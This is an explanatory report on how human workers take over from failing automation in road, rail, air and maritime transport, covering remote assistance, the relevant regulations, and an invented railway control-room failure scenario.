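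In 2025, Waymo commissioned the certification company TÜV SÜD to audit its remote assistance. The auditors spent several days at one of its centres and confirmed that Waymo's practices matched the industry's guidance. This is better evidence than Waymo's word alone, but the audit covered training and procedures, so it doesn't show how often assistants are wrong or how the cars respond when they are.

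### What test drivers say

Robotaxi test drivers sit in the vehicle and must take over when the automated driving goes wrong. SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* reports at least 24 injuries from sudden braking and swerving at Waymo and Zoox in 2024 and 2025, based on records that TechCrunch obtained from the American workplace-safety regulator. In one case, a fast-moving steering wheel caught a Waymo test driver's hand and bent it until he heard a crack.

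These accounts describe physical hazards that simulators can't reproduce. A driver who is ready to take over keeps their hands near the wheel, where the wheel can injure them. Zoox drivers also described total shutdowns of the automated system in which the car braked abruptly. The driver has to work out what happened and take control while being thrown against the seat belt.

In BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*, Waymo responds to the injuries by pointing to tens of millions of miles driven with people at the wheel. Zoox says hard braking is sometimes necessary and the injuries were few compared with the miles driven. That may well be true, but injuries per mile don't show how often the braking was a mistake. In at least two incidents, a Waymo car braked hard for no clear reason.

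Zoox recalled its cars in 2025 after an investigation into abrupt braking and says it fixed the defect, but its test drivers said in July 2026 that the cars still braked too hard. Both may be right, because the drivers were in modified Toyota Highlanders, whereas Zoox carries passengers in a purpose-built robotaxi. To settle the dispute, Zoox would need to publish hard-braking events by vehicle type and software version, with a judgement on whether each was necessary.

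### What controllers and other transport workers say

A proposed system-based licence would certify an air traffic controller to operate a particular traffic-management system, which would supply much of the information about local geography, procedures and traffic patterns that controllers now learn. Supporters think it could help address staff shortages, since controllers could move between places more easily. IFATCA's *System-Based Licence Policy Review* (2025), a working paper by the international controllers' federation, opposes licences based solely on systems and proposes making that opposition permanent policy.

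The federation argues that controllers rely on tacit knowledge, which comes from experience and is hard to put into words. A controller may sense that two flows of traffic are about to become awkward before any rule is close to being broken. IFATCA also lists local knowledge that matters in an emergency, such as terrain, radio frequencies and the places where conflicts tend to occur. If the system normally supplies this knowledge, a controller who never learned it will lack it when the system fails. The paper adds that controllers must be able to recognise failing equipment and need a way to switch the automation off.

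This is a position statement and contains no survey or test of controllers. The federation also represents people who might lose bargaining power if they became easier to replace. Even so, its argument is consistent with the pilot experiments, in which mental skills suffered most. A fair test would compare locally trained controllers with system-trained ones in a simulator after the automation fails. It should also account for the effects of a controller shortage, because a control room that can't fill its shifts already runs a reduced service.

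Remote work can make local knowledge harder to use even when staff have it. IFATCA describes a failure in August 2024 at Brașov, the only Romanian airport with a remote control tower. The video feed to the remote centre failed in the evening, so the controllers couldn't see the airport, however well they may have known it. Flights stopped until the next morning.

Waymo certifies its remote assistants for types of task, and they answer requests from whichever car needs help. This is similar to the arrangement IFATCA opposes, but it is easier to defend for a car that can wait for an answer than for an aircraft that can't stop. It could still be a weakness when the right answer depends on local knowledge, such as knowing that a street is the only way into a fire station.

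Surveys cover more kinds of workers but provide less information about takeovers. In *Adapting to the future*, Polydoropoulou, Thanopoulou and colleagues (2023) used five focus groups, a ten-question poll and a questionnaire to study how automation affects jobs across European transport, including ports and shipping. The respondents were workers, employers and others who came to a project workshop or were contacts of the project's partners. Polydoropoulou and colleagues warn that the sample's size and representativeness limit the results.

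Its respondents' answers suggested that automation would affect some groups more than others, especially people near retirement and part-time workers without access to retraining. This finding is mainly about jobs, but it also matters for takeovers, because workers near retirement are often the ones who learned to do the task by hand. If they leave early because nobody retrains them, the company loses the people best able to teach manual operation.

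Railway unions and employers agree that workers have had too little say. *Social partner project on employability in rail*, published by the European Transport Workers' Federation (ETF), summarises a joint report by ETF and the railway companies' association, written after four workshops and a conference. The report concludes that the automation drive has "largely neglected" railway workers' needs, and asks for their involvement at every stage. This too is a position statement, though it carries more weight because employers also signed it. The 15 licensed train drivers who tried a prototype remote train gave more specific views, but they were judging a trial rather than a job they did every day.

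None of these surveys, statements or company letters measures whether a worker succeeds in a rare emergency. A remote assistant may feel well prepared and have an excellent record on thousands of routine questions, yet never have faced a blackout or a car with someone trapped beneath it. Companies already record their remote sessions, so they could compare how assistants perform in rare cases and in routine ones. They could also ask the assistants afterwards what they had needed to know but couldn't find on the screen.

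## What rules and standards require

Seven American companies described their remote staff to Senator Markey in early 2026, and training, shifts and connection delays varied widely among them. Lawmakers and regulators are now writing rules for human takeovers, but many of the most relevant ones aren't binding yet.

### What is in force in December 2026

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted what Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) calls the first international regulation for fully driverless systems. But a formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, still describes it as a draft. Member governments have six months to object, and the regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth of them do. It therefore can't be in force before the end of January 2027.

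The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, has finished a voluntary code for cargo ships that run some functions autonomously or by remote control. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026) contains the text and invites governments to apply it from 1 July 2026. Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026) reports that the IMO plans to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032.

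EASA (2026) has proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. According to Unmanned Airspace (2025), a second proposal is due to add them to the regulations for each part of aviation.

| Rules | What they cover | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 | Level 3 cars that keep their lane on suitable roads | In force since 2021 |
| UN Regulation 185 | Automated cars, buses and lorries | Draft |
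| California's autonomous vehicle regulations | Automated vehicles, remote staff and emergency response | Emergency provisions in force since 1 July 2026 |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Automated vehicles with or without a responsible person on board | Passed, but the full approval scheme is planned for late 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Road traffic management and some products | Start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
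| EU railway operating rules | Main-line railways, including degraded operation | In force |
| IMO code | Autonomous and remotely operated cargo ships | Voluntary |
| EASA's AI specifications | AI in aviation | Proposed |

### What the EU AI Act reaches

Two articles of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, are most directly relevant to takeover, and both apply to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. One of them, Article 14, requires the maker to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, guard against relying on it too much, override it and stop it safely.

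Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. Deployers must also monitor the system and suspend its use if it appears to create a serious risk. For a road authority whose AI closes tunnel lanes after a crash, this means having someone on shift who knows how the system can fail and has the authority to overrule it without a manager's approval.

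That tunnel system would probably come directly under the Act, which lists AI safety components used to manage road traffic as high-risk. The duties for such systems start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI safety components in certain regulated products, such as cable cars, start on 2 August 2028.

The Act treats the automated car approaching the tunnel differently, because it leaves the detailed rules for cars, trains, aircraft and ships' equipment to the EU law on each type of product. Lawmakers must take account of Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act when they write AI rules for these products. EASA presents its proposed specifications for the aviation domains identified in Article 108 as a response to that section.

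The duty to design for human oversight (Article 14) carries over to the law on cars and aircraft because it is in Section 2. The duty to assign competent people (Article 26) is outside that section, so it does not carry over automatically. This may make little difference to airlines, which already have to train their pilots under aviation law. It could matter more for remote assistance, which vehicle law has barely begun to define.

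### Warning the worker in time

UN Regulation 157 has the most precise rules on takeover requests, which it calls transition demands. The car must make the signal more insistent within 4 seconds. If the driver doesn't respond, the car must normally wait at least 10 seconds from the start of the request before it begins to stop. It should then brake no harder than about 4 metres per second squared. After a severe failure it may begin to stop immediately, so drivers can't always count on having 10 seconds.

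Ten seconds is far longer than the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, but slightly shorter than the earlier estimate of 10.7 seconds for drivers to settle their steering. A slow driver has some protection because the car stops rather than continuing with no one in control.

The car needs much more distance at higher speeds. At 60 km/h, it travels 167 metres in 10 seconds and another 35 metres while braking. At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation now allows, it travels 361 metres in 10 seconds and another 163 metres while braking. To give the full 10-second warning and still stop before a fixed obstacle, a car travelling at 130 km/h would have to detect the obstacle more than half a kilometre away.

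Britain's Act requires that the driver get enough time to prepare and take control, but it doesn't set a fixed period. The car must keep driving safely in the meantime and deal safely with a driver who never responds. The IMO's code likewise calls for "ample time and sufficient information" for a crew member or remote operator to understand the situation and take control.

How much time is ample depends on what the operator was doing before. A ship travelling at 12 knots two nautical miles from a reef will reach it in ten minutes. That is probably enough for someone who has been watching this ship, but not for someone who has spent the past hour dealing with a fire on another. To follow the code, a company therefore has to find out how long its own operators need to take over, including those who start with no idea where the ship is.

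Most of these duties depend on the system detecting its own problem. Under the IMO's code, operators should get an alert when a critical system exceeds its design limits or is about to. At the highest level of automation in the SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Automation roadmap*, a plan for European air traffic control, the system would suggest giving controllers a larger role when it identified a risk of leaving its design limits. Neither arrangement helps if the system misjudges how close it is to those limits or whether it has passed them.

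Requirements that let people check the system matter more when it fails silently. Under the IMO's code, operators should be able to verify the accuracy of the system's output at any time, and Article 14 of the AI Act similarly covers detecting abnormal behaviour. These provisions make it possible for a worker to notice a silent failure, but only if the worker is monitoring the system.

### Supplying the right information

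The IMO's code comes closest to the handover list in the theory section. It defines situation awareness in the same three parts as Endsley. Under the code, an alert should give the operator enough information to work out the consequences and choose an action, and the display should show at least the cause on request. Where practicable, there should be only one alert for each situation. The crew of Air France 447 got several alerts and a list of consequences, but no message identifying the cause.

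The code also states that two places must not be able to control the ship at once, and that both the ship and the remote centre should clearly show which has control. Any place where people navigate the ship needs access to the voyage plan. The provisions on transferring control call for "all necessary information" but don't mention the automation's recent actions or doubtful sensor readings, so a company that designed its handover screen from these provisions alone could easily leave out both.

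People outside the vehicle need information too. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) lists a two-way voice link and a visible indicator of the automated driving system's status among the design requirements, and both would help a firefighter. Without the indicator, someone standing in front of a stationary car may not know whether it could drive off. California also requires access to a manual override and yearly updates to companies' plans for working with emergency crews, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

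The UN's draft regulation on automated driving is much less clear about remote staff. It refers to remote functions 19 times but defines only remote termination, according to a proposal listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Under the proposal, the next version would distinguish remote monitoring, assistance and intervention. The proposal includes definitions developed with an international standard, ISO 26361.

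The distinction between advice and remote driving affects what a company must give its staff. If a company can classify an answer like the one about the school bus in Austin as advice, it may see no need to give them the live, complete picture that a remote driver would get.

### Training people for the task

Rules on training usually require a starting qualification and some instruction in the new job. California now sets licensing and training requirements for remote drivers and assistants, some of whom need a permit. Under the IMO's code, remote operators should have at least the qualifications that the international convention on seafarers' training requires, plus extra training in remote work. Crews and remote operators should practise together for emergencies and system failures, which would exercise the coordination that pilot experiments left out.

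The code is weaker on keeping skills up. It calls for staff to "always be able and prepared" to assume the autonomous functions but sets no interval for practising takeovers. Bainbridge's argument and the tests on airline pilots suggest that a requirement alone does not keep people prepared. The code's instruction that companies design watch duties to keep people attentive is more useful because designers can act on it, for example by having operators predict the ship's next turn before the system makes it.

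National authorities may also accept remote work in place of time at sea when an operator renews a certificate. This is sensible if the operator will only work remotely, since sea time would refresh skills the job doesn't use. But an operator who has spent five years supervising may have handled very few ships directly, and the renewed certificate would not show this. Authorities could ask how much of the experience involved taking control.

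European plans for air traffic control raise a similar problem. In its roadmap, SESAR expects controllers' competence to depend on operating the system rather than on knowing particular sectors, and licensing to change accordingly. The controllers' federation opposes a move in this direction. There is time to test the idea, since SESAR doesn't expect the highest level of automation until 2045, and then only for certain phases of flight.

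EASA warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests that authorities ask applicants whether the role they expect a person to play is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. That is the right question for a company that expects someone to supervise for months without incident and then diagnose an unfamiliar fault in a minute. For now, an authority may choose not to ask it.

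### Having enough people

An operator who meets every training requirement may still be busy with another vehicle when needed. The IMO's code therefore calls for enough staff to handle degraded operation, fallback and emergencies as well as normal running. A centre that operates several ships should have a staffing document for each one, plus a master plan that the relevant national authorities approve. Adding even a second ship to an operator's workload may mean reviewing the original approval.

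The master plan is important because staffing that looks adequate for each ship may be inadequate for the whole fleet. Suppose three operators look after 12 ships, and any ship in trouble needs one operator's full attention. The staffing would meet the requirements in each ship's document, because an operator could always drop routine work to help that ship. But if a satellite fault affected six ships at once, three of them would have no operator. The code also classifies abnormal conditions affecting more than one ship as alarms, which should help the centre recognise a common-cause failure early.

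California requires a 30-second response time on the communication link between emergency responders and autonomous vehicle companies. This requirement was not yet in force during the San Francisco blackout, when dispatchers' calls to Waymo's hotline took an average of five minutes each. Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements* (2026) dates the emergency provisions to 1 July 2026.

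To meet the 30-second standard in a surge, a company needs spare staff or a way to bring them in quickly. But it could meet the standard by having someone answer the phone and say that a specialist will call back. The police officer in Austin also needed help getting into the car and switching off its driving system, and that took far longer than making contact.

Britain's Act makes a licensed operator responsible for journeys with nobody in charge on board, including detecting and responding to problems. It is therefore at least clear that the operator has to find the staff. In the school bus and blackout cases, the company that built the driving system also ran the service, but another operator might buy its vehicles from one company and its remote assistance from another.

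### Stopping safely and keeping the service running

Road and shipping rules both include a duty to reach a safe state. Under UN Regulation 157, the car does this by stopping. A ship can't always stop where it is, so the IMO's code calls for fallback states, which are conditions that designers have chosen and tested in advance. Depending on the risks, a ship may need more than one independent fallback state available at any time. It should be able to drop anchor by remote command or automatically, and the operator should get an alert if the ship can't reach any fallback state.

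The code also covers the return from a fallback state to normal operation. Many rules about safe stopping leave this out, although a service often needs people most at this stage. An operator has to know what conditions the ship must meet before it resumes, and who may decide that it has met them.

Railways have the clearest duty to plan for continuing service. Under EU operating rules, the company that manages the track must work with train companies to agree and publish contingency measures for degraded operation, and to settle who is responsible for what. This applies whether the cause is a broken signal or an AI system that stops planning routes. But a published measure such as "drivers proceed under manual control" works only if enough drivers on shift can drive manually. The EU rules don't cover metros, which follow national or local requirements.

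California's rules do more to protect other services from a failed fleet than to keep the fleet itself running. Local emergency officials can order companies to keep out of an area, and the companies must direct their vehicles to leave within two minutes of getting the message. Companies now need a reliable way to act on such orders, but Waymo's incident-response manager wouldn't promise one in March 2026.

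The motor vehicle department's summary of the emergency provisions lists deadlines for answering responders and leaving an area, but none for removing a car that can't move. A car that is boxed in can't leave when ordered to. The provisions had been in effect for three days when Waymo cars ran out of power in San Francisco's holiday traffic.

A British proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) would amend the UN regulation to include guidance on how automated vehicles should respond to police and other road safety officials. The car could hand control to a suitable person on board. Otherwise, remote staff could intervene or the official could drive. The last option would cover what the officer in Austin did, although an officer would still need to know how to get into the car.

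### Fixed numbers or goals

Whether regulators should set more numbers is in dispute. So far, they have set them for some duties and written goals for others.

| Duty | Examples of fixed numbers | Examples of goals |
|---|---|---|
| Warn the worker | Stronger signal within 4 seconds (UN 157) | Alert before a system exceeds its limits (IMO) |
| Allow enough time | Normally 10 seconds before an automatic stop (UN 157) | "Ample time" (IMO) |
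| Supply information | None in these rules | Enough to understand and act (IMO) |
| Ensure competence | None for how often to practise takeovers | Staff prepared to take over (IMO) |
| Staff the function | 30-second response to emergency crews (California) | Enough people for emergencies (IMO) |
| Reach a safe state | A limit on normal braking (UN 157) | Fallback without intolerable risk (IMO) |
| Keep the service running | None for restoring service | Agreed contingency measures (EU rail) |

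Senator Markey's office (2026) argues for binding federal standards on remote assistance, including link delay, qualifications, location and reporting. It points out that companies currently decide for themselves how much delay is dangerous. California's deadlines reflect a similar preference for rules that an outsider can check. A fire department can time how long a company takes to answer, and the company can't defend a five-minute wait by citing a good overall safety record.

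A fixed time limit may apply to the wrong delay. Waymo's typical connection would meet a limit of 300 milliseconds, but that limit would not have reduced the queue during the blackout. A fixed limit can also discourage companies from improving beyond it, or give them a reason to concentrate on the part of the process that regulators time.

The groups behind the UN regulation prefer a performance-based approach. According to meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative said the drafts depend less on strict pass-or-fail tests than on safety management, monitoring in service and a safety case, which is a company's structured argument, with evidence, that its system is safe enough. The carmakers' international association welcomed the outcome. The IMO also chose goals that don't depend on a particular technology, and EASA wants the amount of evidence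 to reflect the risk and how heavily people rely on the system.

A rule that sets a goal, such as giving people "ample time" to take over, is useful because the time they need varies. Ten seconds is plenty for a driver who is already looking at the road but far too short for a remote operator who has to open a new case. The same goal can cover both, and regulators don't have to rewrite it whenever the technology changes. But an authority has to judge whether the company's evidence supports its claim, and the company usually holds most of the data. If the authority lacks the staff or expertise to challenge the company, it may end up accepting whatever time the system provides as "ample".

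Some who support the UN rules still see them as incomplete. China's representative said its national regulation would build on the related global draft but add more detailed provisions. FIA, the international motoring federation, calls the rules the start of an evolving framework rather than definitive validation of the technology (*First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*). In the United States, the federal road-safety regulator is updating its guidance and accepting comments until 31 July 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026), but the guidance is voluntary, so the update won't produce the binding standards Markey wants.

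Fixed numbers seem best where an outsider is waiting and the task is much the same each time, such as answering a call from a fire crew. Goals are better for the time a worker needs to take over, provided the company must state its own figure and let the authority test it. UN Regulation 157 already combines the two, since it requires the car to give the driver enough time for a safe takeover and to observe the ten-second minimum. Regulators could do the same for stranded robotaxis by keeping the 30-second limit for answering and requiring each company to commit to a time for clearing the road, including when many of its cars have stopped at once.

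## Designing and testing a workflow for takeover

Once a company knows how long its staff need to take over, it has to design the service to give them that time. If a safety case relies on a person, that person's information, time, skill and authority are parts of the system. Engineers who claim that a train can stop have to state the stopping distance and test it on wet rails. Similarly, a claim that "the dispatcher will take over" needs to specify how soon the dispatcher will act, what they will know, what practice they will have had and whose permission they will need.

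In an invented example, a railway control room runs the busiest part of a city network, including a tunnel. At the evening peak, 60 trains an hour enter the area and each takes half an hour to cross it, so about 30 are inside at any moment. An AI rescheduling tool decides which train goes first at each junction and sends the routes to the signalling, while two dispatchers and a supervisor watch. At 17:42 on a weekday, the tool stops receiving train positions from the northern part of the area and keeps planning with the last ones it received.

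Mussi, Metelli and colleagues write in *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures* that railways are exploring tools of this kind. In the most automated version, the tool finds problems and acts on them, while supervisors review its performance and adjust settings such as which trains get priority. Railways are also considering a version in which people and the AI work out each change together. Dispatchers who had helped make the current plan would probably know it better when the tool failed, but the paper sets out challenges and proposals and doesn't test either version.

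### Could the railway avoid urgent takeovers?

The main alternative to preparing people for an urgent takeover is to make sure nobody has to perform one. The railway has already done part of this. Its interlocking, a conventional protection system, prevents conflicting routes from being set at the same time, so a bad plan from the AI tool can delay trains but can't send two of them onto the same piece of track.

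How much redundancy a service needs depends on how well its workers respond when automation fails. According to a report from the FAA, the American aviation regulator, designers of highly automated air traffic control must find out how quickly and effectively controllers respond to unexpected failures before deciding how much redundancy to require.

Suppose the rail tool fails ten times a year and a failed takeover could cause a collision. If the railway would accept no more than one collision in 100 years, no more than one takeover in 1,000 could fail. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, the railway would need about 3,000 drills in a row without a failure. No control room could run that many, so the railway needs automatic protection against collisions however good its dispatchers are.

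With the interlocking in place, the worst likely result of a failed takeover is a train stuck in the tunnel. If the railway would accept this once every two years, it could tolerate one failure in every 20 takeovers. Showing that the failure rate is no higher than this would take 59 successful drills in a row, which is a lot of work but possible.

A second copy of the tool would help less than it seems, because the same fault can stop both copies. If each copy is out of action for one hour in 1,000, and the two fail independently, both will be down for one hour in a million. But if 5 per cent of failures affect both copies, that rises to about 50 hours in a million. Britain's flight-planning system and its backup failed together in this way. A simpler backup, such as a fixed order of priority at each junction, would run the trains less efficiently but share fewer faults with the AI tool.

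A safe stop can replace an urgent takeover only if the vehicle remains safe while stopped and staff can restart the service without rushing. A train at a platform with its doors open meets both conditions, but a full train stopped in a tunnel gets hotter, so dispatchers still have to move it within minutes.

### Following a failure through the control room

Eurocontrol's Recovery from Automation Failure Tool (RAFT) gives groups assessing a new air traffic management system a method for working out in advance how staff will deal with a failure. *Managing System Disturbances in ATM* (Shorrock and Straeter, 2004) describes the framework behind it, which adapts an earlier model of recovery from failure and draws on published research and 31 interviews with controllers, engineers and managers at four European centres. The analysis excluded one interview, with a military controller.

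The table applies the framework's six parts to the railway.

| Part | What the group works out | In the rail case |
|---|---|---|
| Context | What will help or hinder recovery | It is the peak, and one dispatcher is new |
| Cause | The fault, and how the organisation let it happen | A network fault; a software update had removed the check for old data |
| Problem | What failed, and which function the staff lose | The tool sends routes based on old positions |
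| Effects and exposure | Who is affected, and for how long | 30 trains, with another entering every minute |
| Recovery | How staff will detect, understand and deal with the problem | A dispatcher takes control while an engineer looks for the fault |
| Outcome | Whether recovery worked, and what to do if it didn't | Trains move again, but a queue forms outside the area |

Recovery means different things to controllers and engineers. Controllers work out what the failure means for traffic and limit the harm, while engineers find the cause and repair it. Either group can succeed while the other is still struggling. If the rail engineer restores the missing data at 17:50, the tool may be working again, but it will have no record of how dispatchers moved trains during the failure.

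The interviews showed large gaps in preparation. All four centres had procedures for aircraft emergencies, but only two had procedures to help controllers deal with failures of their own systems. One of those two issued separate "fallback briefs" for controllers and supervisors. Many controllers had no suitable refresher training in recovery, and in two centres only the older controllers had learned to separate aircraft without radar.

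Procedures can also start in the wrong place. If a procedure is headed "Loss of northern position data", the dispatcher has to diagnose the fault before finding the right page. Shorrock and Straeter describe how the nuclear industry dealt with this by writing procedures that begin with symptoms. The railway could do the same by telling dispatchers to take control if any of these happens:

- The tool and the signalling disagree about a train's position for 20 seconds.
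- The tool produces no new plan for 30 seconds.
- A dispatcher can't explain two of the tool's decisions in a row.

Any dispatcher may act on any of these without asking the supervisor. An alarm can detect the first two, but the third, which is meant to catch silent failures, depends on someone paying attention. Shorrock and Straeter expected future failures to be more subtle, with data that were wrong instead of missing. At one centre, a yellow cross appeared over the radar picture after a major failure, which nobody could miss. Late flight details were much harder to recognise as a fault.

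When an air traffic control centre lost its flight-data system, its managers first stopped new traffic from entering its airspace. They recalled all staff to the control room so that controllers could work in pairs, with one directing aircraft and the other coordinating and writing flight details by hand. They then raised traffic from zero to a level the staff could manage. One centre declared manual operation if the system had not recovered within six minutes. These accounts come from interviews, which did not measure how well the procedures worked.

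Low and Donohoe (2001) simulated radar failures in what Shorrock and Straeter call a rare study of such failures. Over three days, controllers handled two busy London sectors while the radar failed completely or lost the labels that identify aircraft and give their height. When the labels disappeared, controllers searched the screen more slowly and concentrated on the area around Heathrow and Gatwick, paying little or no attention elsewhere. After a complete radar failure, they kept scanning the blank screen for a while as though the aircraft were still on it. Their awareness declined as the failure went on, mainly because they became less accurate about where the aircraft were.

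This suggests that dispatchers should stop or slow the traffic early, while they still remember where everything is. The simulation doesn't validate RAFT, because it did not compare the method's predictions with what controllers did. Shorrock and Straeter propose that such comparisons could verify RAFT, and they recommend further testing. *Controller recovery from equipment failures in air traffic control* (Subotic, Schuster and colleagues, 2014) offers a framework for quantifying the context of a recovery, which would make predictions easier to check. The railway could start with a simpler check. If the assessment group predicts that a dispatcher will hold the trains within a minute, for example, someone can time it.

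### When several things go wrong

A system degrades gracefully if it reduces its service after a failure without shutting down completely. In their NASA literature review, *Towards Designing Graceful Degradation into Trajectory Based Operations*, Edwards and Lee use a definition that includes the people in the system and requires it to stay safe until demand has fallen to what it can still handle. They warn that automation may allow more aircraft into the airspace than controllers could manage by hand if it failed. An earlier National Academies study credited spare equipment and good communication between staff with helping American air traffic control recover from failures, and urged planners to preserve both when changing the system.

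For *Designing Graceful Degradation into Complex Systems*, Edwards and Lee interviewed 12 retired air traffic controllers, who had worked for an average of 27 years, to learn how controllers prevent a failure from spreading. The controllers described their own experience and imagined handling 20 aircraft in the same airspace under four conditions: normal operations, a failed data link to aircraft, a thunderstorm blocking several routes, and the failure and storm together.

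They said that the data link could be useless in a storm even when it was working, because pilots ask to fly around the weather and the controller has to talk to them directly. Edwards and Lee call this a "functional failure", meaning that the equipment works but no longer does what people need it for. No alarm sounds, and the controller loses the use of the data link just as the workload rises.

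The rail tool could fail in the same way. If flooding closes several lines, it may keep producing valid timetables that ignore what the emergency services need, and the dispatchers will spend their time rejecting them. The railway should add a fourth trigger, such as dispatchers overruling a third of the tool's decisions in a ten-minute period. The supervisor would then decide whether to switch the tool off.

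The controllers' methods for dealing with trouble varied, but most aimed to gain time or space. They had learned these methods through experience, not formal teaching, so newer controllers may know fewer of them. Events that were both sudden and unexpected were the hardest to handle, because nobody had a plan ready. This is a reason to give dispatchers a first action that works for almost any failure, and to leave a few platforms free in the timetable so they have somewhere to put trains.

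The controllers' impression that problems multiply instead of adding up is plausible, but the interviews can't show how much worse combined failures are. The controllers were volunteers, all men who had worked in California, and nobody measured their performance. Edwards and Lee also drew a diagram of a "system envelope", the limits within which people, technology and the environment can vary before the whole system declines, but they say nobody has validated it. Their advice to test several problems together is still sound, since a test with a single fault in good weather would never reveal a functional failure.

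### Trials of displays and shared tasks

One way to keep people ready is to change how much the automation does as conditions change. Veyrié and colleagues describe an air traffic assistant that can recommend actions or carry out minor tasks subject to a veto. It would choose its mode based on the traffic, the controller's tasks and the controller's readiness, which it might estimate from signals such as brain activity and heart rhythm. It would also look a short way ahead so that it could change modes before a busy period.

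Veyrié and colleagues want changes in the tool's share of the work to be predictable, and they want controllers to be able to reverse them. They refined these requirements in workshops with expert controllers. They reject a simpler design in which the tool takes over more of the work whenever people are busy, which would leave controllers least involved when a failure would be hardest to handle. Their paper specifies a design but doesn't measure whether it improves performance. They leave that to a companion paper with preliminary trials.

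Older experiments reviewed by Shorrock and Straeter more directly support handing work back to people during normal operation. Parasuraman (1992) found that people were better at detecting failures if they took manual control at intervals. In a later experiment, people did two flying tasks by hand while an automated system monitored the engines and sometimes missed a fault. They were 60 per cent less likely to catch its mistakes if its reliability stayed constant than if it varied. Simulator sessions could expose dispatchers to the failures that a good rail tool rarely produces, but nobody should make the tool itself less reliable to keep them alert.

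Making the automation easier to see may do little to help people notice its failures. Singh and colleagues (1997) moved the monitored display to the centre of the screen, and the 12 participants did not detect significantly more failures. Highlighting can do harm. In another experiment, pilots often chose a target that the system had wrongly highlighted, although they could see the correct one and knew what it was. A rail display that shows only the tool's intended route could mislead dispatchers in the same way. It should also show the train positions from the signalling, so that dispatchers can see when the plan doesn't fit them.

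Warning people about overreliance may not be enough. Mosier and Skitka (1998) found that teaching students about it reduced their mistakes, but the same training had no significant effect on experienced pilots. The railway would probably do better to let experienced dispatchers practise catching wrong plans.

None of these experiments tests a display of the AI's uncertainty in a control room or a staged handover, in which a person starts with one simple action and takes on the rest of the job over several minutes. The railway's design below uses both, so it is a proposal until the railway has tested it.

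### The railway's first half-hour

| Time | What happens | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| 17:42:00 | The tool loses the northern positions and keeps planning | Nobody knows yet |
| 17:42:20 | An alarm reports the mismatch; the tool stops sending routes | Automatic |
| 17:42:40 | One command holds trains at platforms | Either dispatcher |
| 17:43 | Neighbouring control rooms stop sending trains | Supervisor |
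| 17:43 to 17:53 | Trains between stations move up to platforms | Both dispatchers |
| 17:53 | Trains begin running to a reduced timetable | Supervisor |
| 18:13 | New trains enter, at no more than 36 an hour | Supervisor |

The first handover message fits on one screen. It states that the tool has stopped sending routes, that the dispatchers now control the whole area, and that they shouldn't trust the train positions the tool shows in the north. It also names the train that needs a decision first. The rest of the record, including the tool's recent changes and the routes it has already set, stays on a second screen until the trains are at platforms.

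Holding trains is a good first action because dispatchers don't need to know the cause or have a full picture of the traffic. But stopping every train where it is would be a mistake, because only 18 of the 30 are at platforms and the other 12 would be stuck between stations. Nine of those 12 have a free platform ahead. The other three can't reach a platform until the train in front leaves, so dispatchers have to release some of the trains they have just held.

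Train 214, one of the three, stops in the tunnel at 17:43, behind Train 207. The railway lets a train stand in the tunnel for at most ten minutes, so Train 214 has to reach the platform by 17:53. Moving Train 207 out and Train 214 in takes four minutes, so the dispatchers must decide by 17:49. Mussi and colleagues describe this calculation for electricity grids, where the "Last Time To Decide" is the deadline minus the time an action needs to take effect. Showing 17:49 on the screen saves the dispatchers from working it out and makes it easier to compare Train 214 with the other two.

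Each person has a separate job. One dispatcher takes the north and the other takes the south. The supervisor limits traffic and talks to neighbouring control rooms, but doesn't route trains, because someone absorbed in one junction can't watch the whole area. An assistant records each manual change and answers the stations. The engineer looks for the fault, but can't reconnect the tool without the supervisor's agreement.

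The limit of 36 trains an hour comes from drills and is lower than the average handling time suggests. Dispatchers spent an average of 90 seconds on each train, which works out to 40 trains an hour each, or 80 for two people. If they kept a quarter of their time free for calls and surprises, they could handle 60, which is the normal peak. A manager who looked only at the average would wrongly conclude that the railway could run its full timetable by hand.

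The slowest dispatcher, however, took an average of 150 seconds. Two people working at that pace could handle 48 trains an hour, or 36 with the same reserve. A limit of 36 therefore works whoever is on shift. At that rate the area contains about 18 trains, so 12 of the original 30 have to leave before new ones enter, which takes 20 minutes. Meanwhile, about 30 trains that would have entered since 17:43 need somewhere else to wait or turn back. The railway has to agree on these places with its neighbours in advance, since nobody could find them during the failure.

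### Returning to automatic operation

Returning to the repaired system can be as demanding as taking over from it. At one centre that Shorrock and Straeter visited, controllers who had been writing flight details by hand might be unable to switch back until traffic fell below the level they had been managing safely. Managers might stop new traffic again, and full recovery could wait until late at night. Controllers may also be too busy to enter the current traffic into the system.

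The railway therefore keeps the tool disconnected for the rest of the peak, even though the engineer has repaired the network by 17:50. Before the supervisor allows the tool to send routes again, the engineer must explain why it used old positions and show that the fault is gone. Replaying the recorded data from 17:42 is the most direct check, because a tool that works with fresh data could still fail if the same gap recurred. Staff then load the current train positions and each manual change.

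From 20:00, the tool makes plans without sending them, and the dispatchers compare its decisions with their own. In two hours, at the evening rate of 24 trains an hour, they can compare decisions for 48 trains. This helps find obvious errors but proves little by itself, because a tool that made mistakes on 6 per cent of trains would still have about one chance in 20 of getting all 48 right.

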